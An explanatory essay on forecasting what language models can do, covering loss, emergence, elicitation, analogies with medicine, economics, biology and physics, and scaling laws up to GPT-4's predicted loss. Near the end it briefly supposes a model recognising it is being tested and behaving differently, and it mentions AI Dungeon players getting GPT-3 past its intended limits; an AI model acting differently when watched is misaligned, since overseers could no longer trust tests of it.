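# Predicting what AI systems will be able to do when their abilities are discovered by experiment

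## How a language model gets its abilities, and what there is to forecast

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that might come next. It can write letters, translate, answer exam questions and produce working software by picking one word after another. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known examples. Their developers trained them on text and then ran tests to find out what they could do, rather than programming in abilities such as translation and arithmetic.

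Important decisions depend on knowing the answer earlier than that. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger model wants to know what the model will be able to do. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons wants to know whether the next model will help attackers, preferably before it is built. How much anyone can know in advance depends on what happens in training.

### Training

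A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic and outputs a list of probabilities. At first the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless. A procedure called backpropagation then works out which small change to each parameter would have brought the output closer to the right answer. The training program makes those changes and repeats the process with the next piece of text.

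In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the right answer is the next token of an existing text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The collections of text can be so large because nobody has to label them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Pretraining produces a base model.

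Guessing the next token can teach a model more than how to produce plausible text, because the best guess at what follows "556 plus 497 equals" depends on the sum, and the best guess at the last line of a proof depends on the steps before it. Training favours any arrangement of the parameters that lowers the error, and nobody specifies which one.

### Loss and perplexity

The error has an exact definition. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the text and average the results. That average is the loss:

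loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, which is why the lecture notes for Stanford's CS324 course on language models describe perplexity as a "branching factor". A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can achieve this because real text is partly unpredictable.

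Developers measure loss on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training. On a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the previous best model under the same conditions. This means the loss fell from about 3.6 to 3.0. Such figures can only be compared reliably when the text and the method of splitting it into tokens are the same. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this objection to comparing different companies' figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

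The loss also doesn't measure usefulness. In an example from the Stanford notes, if you mix 5 percent gibberish into a good model's predictions, its perplexity rises by only about 5 percent, but about one in twenty of the tokens it writes will be nonsense.

### Post-training

A base model only continues text. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet. Post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining, turns it into something people can use. Part of post-training is further training on examples of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely.

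Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models there learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest, among other things. He also notes that the pretraining loss does not depend on any of these. In Raschka's account, by contrast, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and files, lets it apply the knowledge. On this view, post-training mostly brings out what is already in the model. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a similar view in *An Alien Mind*, where he describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought.

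The International AI Safety Report found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Why developers have to test

What a new model can do is "discovered, not designed", according to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET compares neural networks with cars. Plenty of people know how a car's parts combine to make it run, even if its owner doesn't, but nobody knows this about a neural network. Programmers write the learning procedure and the network's simple structure. They don't enter facts, such as that apples grow on trees, and after training the parameters still look like billions of random numbers.

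*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) traces how this came about over three periods. From the 1990s, machine learning programs learned how to perform a task, but experts still chose by hand which features of an image or a sentence the program should look at. Around 2010, deep learning programs began to learn the features as well. With models like GPT-3, developers also had to find out after training which tasks the model could do. Developers at the frontier describe their own work as experimental too. According to *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻 on *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called OpenAI's large training runs unfathomable experiments whose results often stun the company.

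Researchers usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

Scoring a language model requires judgment. Testers put a multiple-choice question to a base model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the candidate answers, but longer answers get lower probabilities just because they are long. Testers can correct for length, or for how common a phrase is in general, but according to the Stanford notes there is no principled way to choose. The test questions may also have been in the training text. Brown and colleagues tried to filter them out of GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and training the model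 again would have cost too much. They estimated the effect on scores afterwards and found it small on most benchmarks.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Until 2020, people normally got a language model to do a particular job by training it further on thousands of worked examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and left the model's parameters unchanged. The prompt typically contained 10 to 100 questions with their answers, followed by one question without an answer. Because the model continues text, it will supply the missing answer if it has picked up the pattern. They called this setting few-shot. They called it one-shot when the prompt had a single example, and zero-shot when it had only an instruction.

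*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, gives a strange example of a model following an unstated rule. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", the model answers 12. The rule is to add the two numbers and then add one more, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic. When given the invented verb "to screeg", defined as "to swing a sword at", GPT-3 could also write a sentence about screeging a tree.

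GPT-3's results on established benchmarks were mixed, but some were surprisingly good. With examples in the prompt, it answered 71.2 percent of TriviaQA's questions correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for a specially trained system that could search a collection of documents. It translated German into English about as well as the best system built for translation. It did poorly on tests of whether one statement follows from another.

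Bommasani and colleagues later wrote that this ability was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". It wasn't specifically trained for, but it was to some extent anticipated. GPT-2, the predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters, had already shown a weak version of it, scoring 4 percent on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that learning from the prompt would improve strongly with size, and they trained GPT-3 to test the idea. It scored 29.9 percent on the same questions. They had expected a gain, but had no way to work out beforehand how large it would be or on which tasks it would appear. When a critic played down the results in a blog post, *gpt 3 a disappointing paper*, a commenter asked what the critic's experience would have predicted for a model of that size, and suspected that there had been no clear prediction.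 The Stanford notes end their summary of GPT-3 by saying that no one knows why this works.

### Elicitation

The GPT-3 experiments also showed how much a score depends on the prompt. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the model scored 14.4 percent with only an instruction, 25.3 percent with one example and 41.5 percent with many. Its parameters were the same each time. On LAMBADA, one example lowered the score from 76.2 to 72.5 percent, while more examples raised it to 86.4 percent. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage should end after exactly one more word.

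Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or a little extra training. Good methods may be discovered only after a model has been tested. In 2022 researchers found that asking a model to think step by step before answering could make it much better at mathematical problems, with no further training. Earlier test results on such problems had therefore understated what the models could do. According to CSET, a test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly show that it lacks one. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that nobody has yet found the right way to ask.

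The same goes for abilities that a developer would rather keep from users. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players soon got it to discuss any subject they liked (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*).

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI use the word "emergent" in two senses, and arguments about prediction often go wrong by confusing them. In the older and broader sense, which comes from the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it arises from the interaction of many parts without anyone having put it there. Bommasani and colleagues use the word this way when they describe behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". As CSET observes, everything a neural network can do is emergent in this sense, so readers can't tell from the word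 whether an ability came as a surprise.

In the narrower sense, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that was not predictable from the smaller models' scores. The standard example is three-digit addition. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of these sums right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 percent and the version with 175 billion got 80 percent. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or result from how the tests are scored.

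GPT-3's trivia scores show why the two meanings of "emergent" need separating. Nobody designed the model's ability to answer trivia questions, so it is emergent in the broad sense. But accuracy on TriviaQA rose smoothly from the smallest version to the largest, so someone could have estimated the largest model's score fairly well by extending the trend from the smaller ones.

### Four things to forecast

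Forecasters can try to predict a language model's loss, its score on a given test, the arrival of a new kind of ability, or what happens when people use the model. Each is harder to predict than the one before, because it has the same uncertainty and adds some of its own.

The loss is the easiest of these to forecast. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller models, predict it from computing power, model size and data. Brown and colleagues extended an earlier trend to about a hundred times as much computing power and saw at most a slight departure from it. The loss is predictable partly because it is an average over an enormous number of small predictions. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to a seasonal average temperature, which is far easier to forecast than the weather on a given day.

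A score on a single test is harder to forecast than the loss. Any one task covers a small part of the text a model might produce, and performance on it can shift sharply while the average over all text barely moves. Post-training and elicitation then change the score without changing the loss. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete in training. The height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. Forecasting when that will happen requires knowing both her progress and the height of the hurdle, and for most tasks nobody knows the equivalent height.

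Forecasting a test score requires a test, and a new kind of ability may have none because nobody has thought to look for it. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as a recommendation system, which nobody had trained them to be, and found that they became steadily more usable for this as they grew. Before that experiment, there was no trend from which to forecast the ability. After OpenAI published the losses of its base models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that not one person had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The claim is sweeping, but GPT-3 fits it. Its developers expected learning from the prompt to improve, but did not say at what loss a model would begin to add three-digit numbers.

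Performance in real use is the hardest thing to predict with a formula. CSET cites an experiment at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drawing up plans for biological attacks. The model did not seem to help. Designing and running trials of this kind took almost a year after the release of GPT-4, the model in question, and it is hard to think of a quick test that could have replaced them. In ordinary work, a small improvement in a model can greatly expand what it can do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought that two models from late 2025 were only incrementally better than the ones before, yet had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many much harder coding problems became solvable.

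## Is deep learning more like medicine, economics, biology or physics?

Forecasters in other fields also have to predict things they cannot work out from theory, and this is much easier in some fields than in others. A physicist can often trust a formula far outside the experiments that suggested it, but a doctor knows rather little about what a drug that cures mice will do in people until people take it. Researchers have compared deep learning with physics, medicine, economics and biology. Each comparison gives a different idea of how much we can learn about the next model from today's models.

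### Medicine

A treatment can be used long before anyone can explain it, as aspirin was. In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, told the Royal Society that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. In 1897 a chemist at the German company Bayer made a pure form of a related compound, acetylsalicylic acid, which the company began selling as aspirin in 1899. Nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever.

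Nobody knew everything aspirin could do, either. Around 1950 Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after throat operations bled more than usual. He guessed that the drug might prevent the clots that cause heart attacks, but he had no proper comparison group. In 1988 a trial with 17,187 heart attack patients showed that aspirin reduced deaths. Over five weeks, 9.4 percent of those on aspirin died of heart or circulatory causes, compared with 11.8 percent of the others. Bayer had been selling the same active ingredient since 1899. Some discoveries about language models also came late, such as the benefit of asking them to think step by step.

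Medical results also generalize poorly. In March 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412, at about 1/500 of a dose that had been safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Researchers later traced the difference to a protein that certain human immune cells carry and the corresponding monkey cells lack. Most failures are less dramatic, but about nine in ten drugs that companies start testing on people never win approval.

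Regulators therefore make companies test drugs in phases. Phase 1 is usually used to find a tolerable dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Monitoring continues after approval because some harms are too rare to show up earlier. Nobody has to forecast the phase 3 result correctly for this system to work, because the phases limit how many people take the drug while the forecast is still poor.

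The philosopher Alex John London proposed in 2019 that AI in medicine could earn trust in the same way. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, sets out his argument. Knowledge of drugs consists largely of associations (people who take this tend to get better) with little theory behind them, and the mechanism is often opaque. The same is true of machine learning. Doctors can still find out reliably whether a drug works by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets it, so randomised trials should work for AI too. Hospitals have already run some, including one of AI-assisted mammogram reading with 80,033 women.

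Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the analogy fails as a prediction. They compare it with an argument from 1785 that Mars probably has inhabitants because it resembles the Earth in several ways. That argument at least has the right form, since the features the two planets supposedly share help to cause life. But opacity and missing theory don't cause randomised trials to work. Long experience with drugs has shown that the trials work in spite of them, and AI has no such record.

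They would keep the analogy as a source of research ideas. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code that turns a four-letter alphabet into a twenty-letter one. This gave biologists ideas to try, though it didn't give them the answer.

Ratti and Zuchowski take from medicine the idea that a drug trial produces a molecule together with information about the dose, the timing, the kinds of patient who benefit and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. They want a machine learning system to come with a similar record of the data and users it was built for, how well it performed and by what measure, and what job it was meant to do. People can then rely on it in a new setting to the extent that the setting falls within the recorded limits. One of their examples is a program that has learned to diagnose COVID-19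 from cough, fever and loss of smell. When the virus mutates and the usual symptoms change, the program gets worse. Someone who knew which symptoms it relied on could have predicted this, but if the system is opaque, possibly nobody knows which ones it uses.

The comparison with medicine is discouraging for forecasters. Each new model is like a new drug, and tests on its predecessor or on smaller versions are like tests on animals. Forecasting may be even harder for models than for drugs, because a drug has a dose and a short list of approved uses, while people use a general-purpose language model for whatever they like, and it is hard to see where anyone would draw the limits.

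### Economics

Economists can rarely run controlled experiments on a whole economy, so they estimate relationships from past data. Those relationships can stop holding when a government starts to base policy on them.

The standard example dates from 1958, when A. W. Phillips published British figures for 1861 to 1957 showing that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar pattern in American prices, and many concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. This looked right for a while, as American unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969 and inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation was 9.1 percent, partly because of the 1973 oil shock and partly because people had come to expect inflation. Workers asked for raises to cover it, firms set their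 prices accordingly, and inflation no longer led to extra jobs.

Robert Lucas turned this into a general warning in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in historical data are a poor basis for policy, because the policy will disturb the patterns. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that a more sophisticated simulation does not solve the problem. The models Lucas criticized were already dynamic ones that followed an economy through time, but a new policy could still invalidate the data behind them.

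According to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), economists responded by moving from large statistical models to smaller ones that specify what people believe and how they would react. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that some economists hold that the old estimates remain usable when a policy departs only a little from past practice, because the public will take a long time to notice the change, but that using them becomes riskier as the departure grows.

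The people around a neural network read forecasts and adjust their plans, even though the network's parameters don't do so during training. If customers and investors choose models by their score on a benchmark, developers have a reason to train for that benchmark, and the score can go up without the broader skill it used to indicate. Similarly, if a law covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because compute had been a good guide to dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason to look for the same abilities at lower compute. The more of them succeeded, the worse a guide compute would become.

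Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, has made the related point that feedback can weaken or reverse a policy's intended effect. A highway built to relieve congestion can attract enough new drivers to make traffic worse. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people grew careless when cases fell and careful when they rose, so many policies had surprisingly little effect. Steinhardt concedes that single neurons don't adapt to policy as drivers do. But a deployed model interacts with users, companies and other AI systems that do adapt, and users who want to get round a safeguard will keep trying.

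### Biology, and why more is different

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone who knew those laws could deduce the rest of science from them. Systems with enough parts behave in new ways, and explaining that behaviour takes new concepts. In Anderson's own field, McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence*, even someone who knows the exact position of every atom in a solid will find it extremely difficult to predict whether the material is a magnet, an insulator or a superconductor. Biologists have had the complete human genome for more than two decades and still struggle to say what many of the differences between people's genomes do.

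Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, applied the idea to AI. One of his examples is machine learning itself, a different kind of AI that more storage made possible. Warren Weaver suggested translating by statistics in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, largely because of hardware limits. IBM's method needed millions of translated sentences, and a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. His other examples are the rise of deep networks once computers were fast enough, GPT-3's learning from the prompt, and networks that suddenly begin to solve new problems long after they have mastered their training examples.

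He concluded that if trends in AI keep breaking more and more often, anyone who forecasts by extending trends should extend that one too, and so expect the others to break.

Steinhardt admitted that his four examples might be cherry-picked, so he looked at how common such changes are in other sciences. He found them nearly everywhere, most of all in biology. For example, an eye needs thousands of cells to make out objects, and a molecule must be long to store a genome. He also thought biology was the science most like machine learning, because evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters during training) both put together simple, well-understood parts in ways that are hard to understand as a whole. He concluded that we should expect emergence in AI by default.

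He went on to argue, though, that findings can hold up even when trends don't. In 2013 researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, could make a network misclassify it. Networks changed a great deal afterwards, but as of 2022 he knew of none that was immune, and the same partial remedy, training on such altered pictures, worked for all of them.

His main historical case is the phage group, which began studying viruses that infect bacteria in the 1940s. The group's work led to restriction enzymes, which became basic tools of genetic engineering, although some biologists had thought the viruses were too simple for anyone to learn much about larger organisms from them. Later, by studying a gut bacterium, Jacques Monod worked out how cells switch genes on and off, and the essentials also held for humans.

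One objection is that living things have machinery in common because they share ancestors, whereas nothing guarantees this for neural networks. Steinhardt answered that the bet on viruses had not seemed obvious beforehand. Findings carry over because of some shared mechanism, which people often identify only afterwards. A reader raised a different objection that I find harder to answer. The phage group already knew a good deal about humans and could tell which findings were likely to matter. An alien who had studied only gut bacteria might conclude that the intelligent inhabitants of Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI forecasters are closer to the alien's position, since nobody has yet examined the larger systems they are trying to predict.

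Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, took a similar view in *Communications of the ACM* (2022), describing the study of large models as a natural science, "even if an ersatz one". Engineers design things for a purpose, he argued, and wouldn't celebrate if a bridge built to withstand hurricanes also turned out to levitate. AI researchers, however, were spending much of their time looking for surprises like this. He expected them to work as biologists do, settling for what they can figure out without proofs or guarantees. They would have one advantage over biologists, because they can intervene in a network much more precisely than in a living body.

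### The case for physics

Steinhardt argued that economists have trouble finding results that hold outside the setting in which they found them because experiments in economics are difficult. Experiments on neural networks are easy, even easier than in biology or physics. If quick controlled experiments are what uncover laws, machine learning should end up closer to biology and physics than to economics.

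He also said it would be evidence for his view if, within the next five years, the science of machine learning uncovered important, robust phenomena that survived repeated sudden changes in what models could do. He would count discoveries by engineers, or by researchers studying the insides of networks. He wrote this early in 2022, so the five years are almost up.

The fullest case for a pass comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The fourteen researchers propose a field called learning mechanics, which would be to networks what mechanics is to moving objects. Training moves a model through the space of its possible parameter values, much as forces move a body through ordinary space. And the equation of motion is no secret, since programmers wrote it:

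new parameters = old parameters − η × slope of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Experimenters can record every parameter at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but billions of interacting parameters are hard to analyze. Simon and colleagues therefore borrow three methods from physics: studying simplified cases that they can solve exactly, taking the limit of infinitely large networks, and looking for simple laws for overall quantities. Boyle found such a law for the pressure of a gas long before anyone could explain it by molecules.

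One of their laws concerns the curvature of the loss, and some simple algebra shows where it comes from. Imagine the loss as a valley, with height ½λx² at distance x from the bottom, where λ measures how sharply the sides curve. The slope at x is λx, so one training step moves the model from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step brings the model nearer to the bottom as long as the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Each step then multiplies x by −0.5 at a curvature of 15 and by −1.5 at a curvature of 25.

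Experiments published in 2021 found that the greatest curvature typically rises during training to about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling, even though by this calculation training should fail at that limit. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stops rising because real valleys aren't perfect parabolas and overshooting pushes the model towards flatter ground. They still can't explain why it rises in realistic networks. Even so, someone who knows the learning rate can predict where the curvature will settle, which is the kind of forecast physicists make.

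A more useful result, from 2022, concerns choosing the learning rate. The best value for a small network is normally wrong for a large one. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how the learning rate and the initial parameter values should change with width. When engineers follow these rules, the best setting stays nearly the same as the network grows, so they can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Jamie Simon told Imbue, the AI company where he is a research fellow, that developers used the technique a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He compared it to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the builder knows from theory how the strength of materials changes with size.

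### Has the field passed Steinhardt's test?

On the whole I'd say yes, but for training and not for abilities.

The learning-rate recipe is important and robust enough for everyday use, and it was found after he set the test. The explanation of the curvature limit also came later, in work from 2022 to 2025. Scaling laws for the loss are the best-known regularity, but researchers had found them by 2020, so only the fact that they have continued to hold can count. That is also less impressive than it looks. Models have since learned to reason at length and to use tools, but much of that happened in post-training, which the pretraining loss doesn't measure, so it barely tested the laws.

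The physics also has limits. The power laws hold within one family of network designs. Researchers have to measure the exponents, which determine how quickly performance improves with more compute, because no theory can reliably calculate them from the data and the design. The cleanest results on curvature apply to a simple training method that uses all the data for every step, and theorists haven't fully extended them to the methods that developers use for large language models. Another regularity, that large networks trained in different ways come to represent the world similarly, depends on how researchers measure similarity.

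Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into a physics of training, a biology that takes trained networks apart to find their mechanisms, and a psychology that deals with a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They acknowledge that the psychology is farthest from learning mechanics. For a forecaster, this is the most serious limit of learning mechanics. Someone could know the final loss and curvature of a training run in advance and still have no idea whether the model could find flaws in software.

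Some people doubt that the physics will ever reach that far. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a post on Windows on Theory, expresses a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists, and compares much of what happens in training to teaching a student a skill. In an online discussion in 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that machine learning was less like modern chemistry than like "ancient culinary arts and medicine", and so young a tradition that it had only a few shallow rules of thumb. He also thought the Wright brothers had understood flight far better than anyone understands language models.

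The comparison with cookery is fairer than it may sound, because a good cook can predict the results of a familiar recipe very well but the effects of a new ingredient rather badly. Simon and colleagues themselves call the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science". But ancient cooks had nothing like the 2/η rule, so Bensinger's description fits what people know about abilities much better than what they know about training.

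### An experiment that happens once

Steinhardt's argument depends on experiments being cheap. They are cheap for small networks, since a researcher can train the same network a hundred times, changing one thing each time and recording everything. The largest training runs are too expensive to repeat like this. Even GPT-3 was too expensive to retrain just to remove the leaked test questions. In the interview with Imbue, Simon said that trying different settings on large models is generally too expensive, just as nobody can build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which one stands up.

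Like a national economy, a frontier training run happens once, with no control group. If the result is surprising, repeating the run to vary one cause at a time would cost too much. But developers can copy the finished model and put it through thousands of tests under identical conditions, which no economist can do with a country. Experiments on a model's behavior are therefore fairly cheap at any size, while experiments on what caused that behavior are cheap only for small models.

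Steinhardt's premise is therefore about half right. Cheap experiments on small models give laws for large ones only if the small models show the same behavior, and some improvements that help small models do nothing for large ones. For the learning rate, engineers know from theory what to hold constant. But small models may lack an ability altogether, which leaves researchers nothing to experiment on. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, so a researcher who had only those could have run many training experiments and learned little about when addition would appear.

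### Three questions that separate the comparisons

None of the four fields is a perfect match, and a forecaster doesn't have to choose one for everything. It is more useful to ask where they disagree. Here is roughly what someone would expect who took each comparison at face value:

| If deep learning is like | Do regularities survive a change of method? | Do small-scale results carry over? | Does the system change when people measure or regulate it? |
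|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Yes, within known limits | Yes, if the right quantities stay constant | Hardly, for objects such as bridges |
| Biology | Often, with exceptions | Often, as from bacteria to humans | Sometimes, as when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug |
| Medicine | Not dependably, so each new drug needs its own trials | Often not | A little, as when patients improve on a placebo |
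| Economics | Not if people change their behaviour | Seldom known, for lack of experiments | Yes, and it can undo the forecast |

Developers keep changing network designs, training data and post-training. If a formula fitted before such a change still works after it, with the same constants, that supports the comparison with physics. If the curve keeps its shape but researchers have to measure the constants again, the formula is still useful, but they can't use it to predict how much the next invention will help.

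Evidence on whether small-scale results carry over to large models has to come from forecasts written down before the large model existed, because it is easy to draw a smooth curve through results that are already in. The answer may also differ from one quantity to another. The loss may be predictable in the way a bridge's strength is, while a particular skill may have to be tested directly, as a drug does.

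**Does the system change when it is measured or regulated?** One sign would be a model that does well on a famous benchmark but much worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Another would be developers shifting their work to whatever a rule leaves out. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, much as Lucas's workers and firms changed what they did because they noticed what the government was doing. Then both the model and the people around it could be reacting, and a forecaster would have to ask whether tests still show how the model behaves the rest of the time.

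## Predicting the loss from the computing power

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can estimate the loss it will reach by training much smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss this way across a ten-thousandfold gap in compute. But in 2026, the losses of OpenAI's successive models departed from their earlier trend within months.

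### Fitting the curve

The developer trains a series of small models by the same method on the same kind of text, and records how much compute each one used and what loss it reached. The usual curve through such points is a power law with a floor:

loss = floor + k × compute^(−b)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The rest, called the excess, shrinks by the same factor each time compute grows tenfold, and the fit determines that factor.

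In an invented example, runs of 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 operations end at losses of 3.70, 3.10 and 2.68. If the floor is 1.70, the excesses are 2.00, 1.40 and 0.98, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 0.7. Three more tenfold increases would reduce the excess to 0.34, which gives a predicted loss of 2.04 for a run of 10^23 operations.

Nobody can measure the floor directly, though, and small runs provide little information about it. If the floor were 1.50, the excesses would be 2.20, 1.60 and 1.18, and the factors between them would be 0.73 and 0.74. In noisy data those factors would look constant, but the forecast for the large run would drop to about 1.97. Researchers therefore fit the curve to many runs instead of three, and trust it less the further they extend it.

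Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error fell as a power law with the amount of training data. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues found similar curves for language models, some spanning more than seven powers of ten. Ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent if the developer divided it sensibly between a larger model and more text. They recommended using most of the extra compute to enlarge the model, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 broadly followed this approach, with fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter.

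### The Hoffmann formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different recommendation in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that treats size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. As a rule of thumb, the compute needed for training is about 6 × N × D operations, with two for each parameter and token to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments.

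For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.0835. The data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.1632. Adding both penalties to the floor gives a loss of about 1.94.

If the developer has ten times the compute and scales parameters and training tokens equally, each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the loss falls to 1.865. A further tenfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.814. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.072, while the second lowers it by only 0.051 and takes ten times as much additional compute.

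The model in the example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to check their analysis. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used roughly the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so it correctly predicted that Chinchilla would be better despite being a quarter of the size. Chinchilla was also more than four times as large as any model used to fit the formula, so the formula was forecasting a new result rather than describing existing ones.

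The formula's constants were less certain than its forecast. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. They also noticed that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500.

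| Constants | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.937 | 1.865 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.82 |

Near the data, the two versions differ by a few hundredths. Their predictions for the distant future differ much more because they have different floors, as in the invented example above.

The new constants also resolve an inconsistency. If a developer has divided the compute between size and data as well as possible, moving a little from one to the other should leave the loss unchanged. Calculus shows that this happens when a times the size penalty equals b times the data penalty. With the original constants, the two products for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. But Hoffmann's other methods supported roughly the split he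 used. With the new constants, both products are about 0.028.

### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any of its partial results, and the final loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

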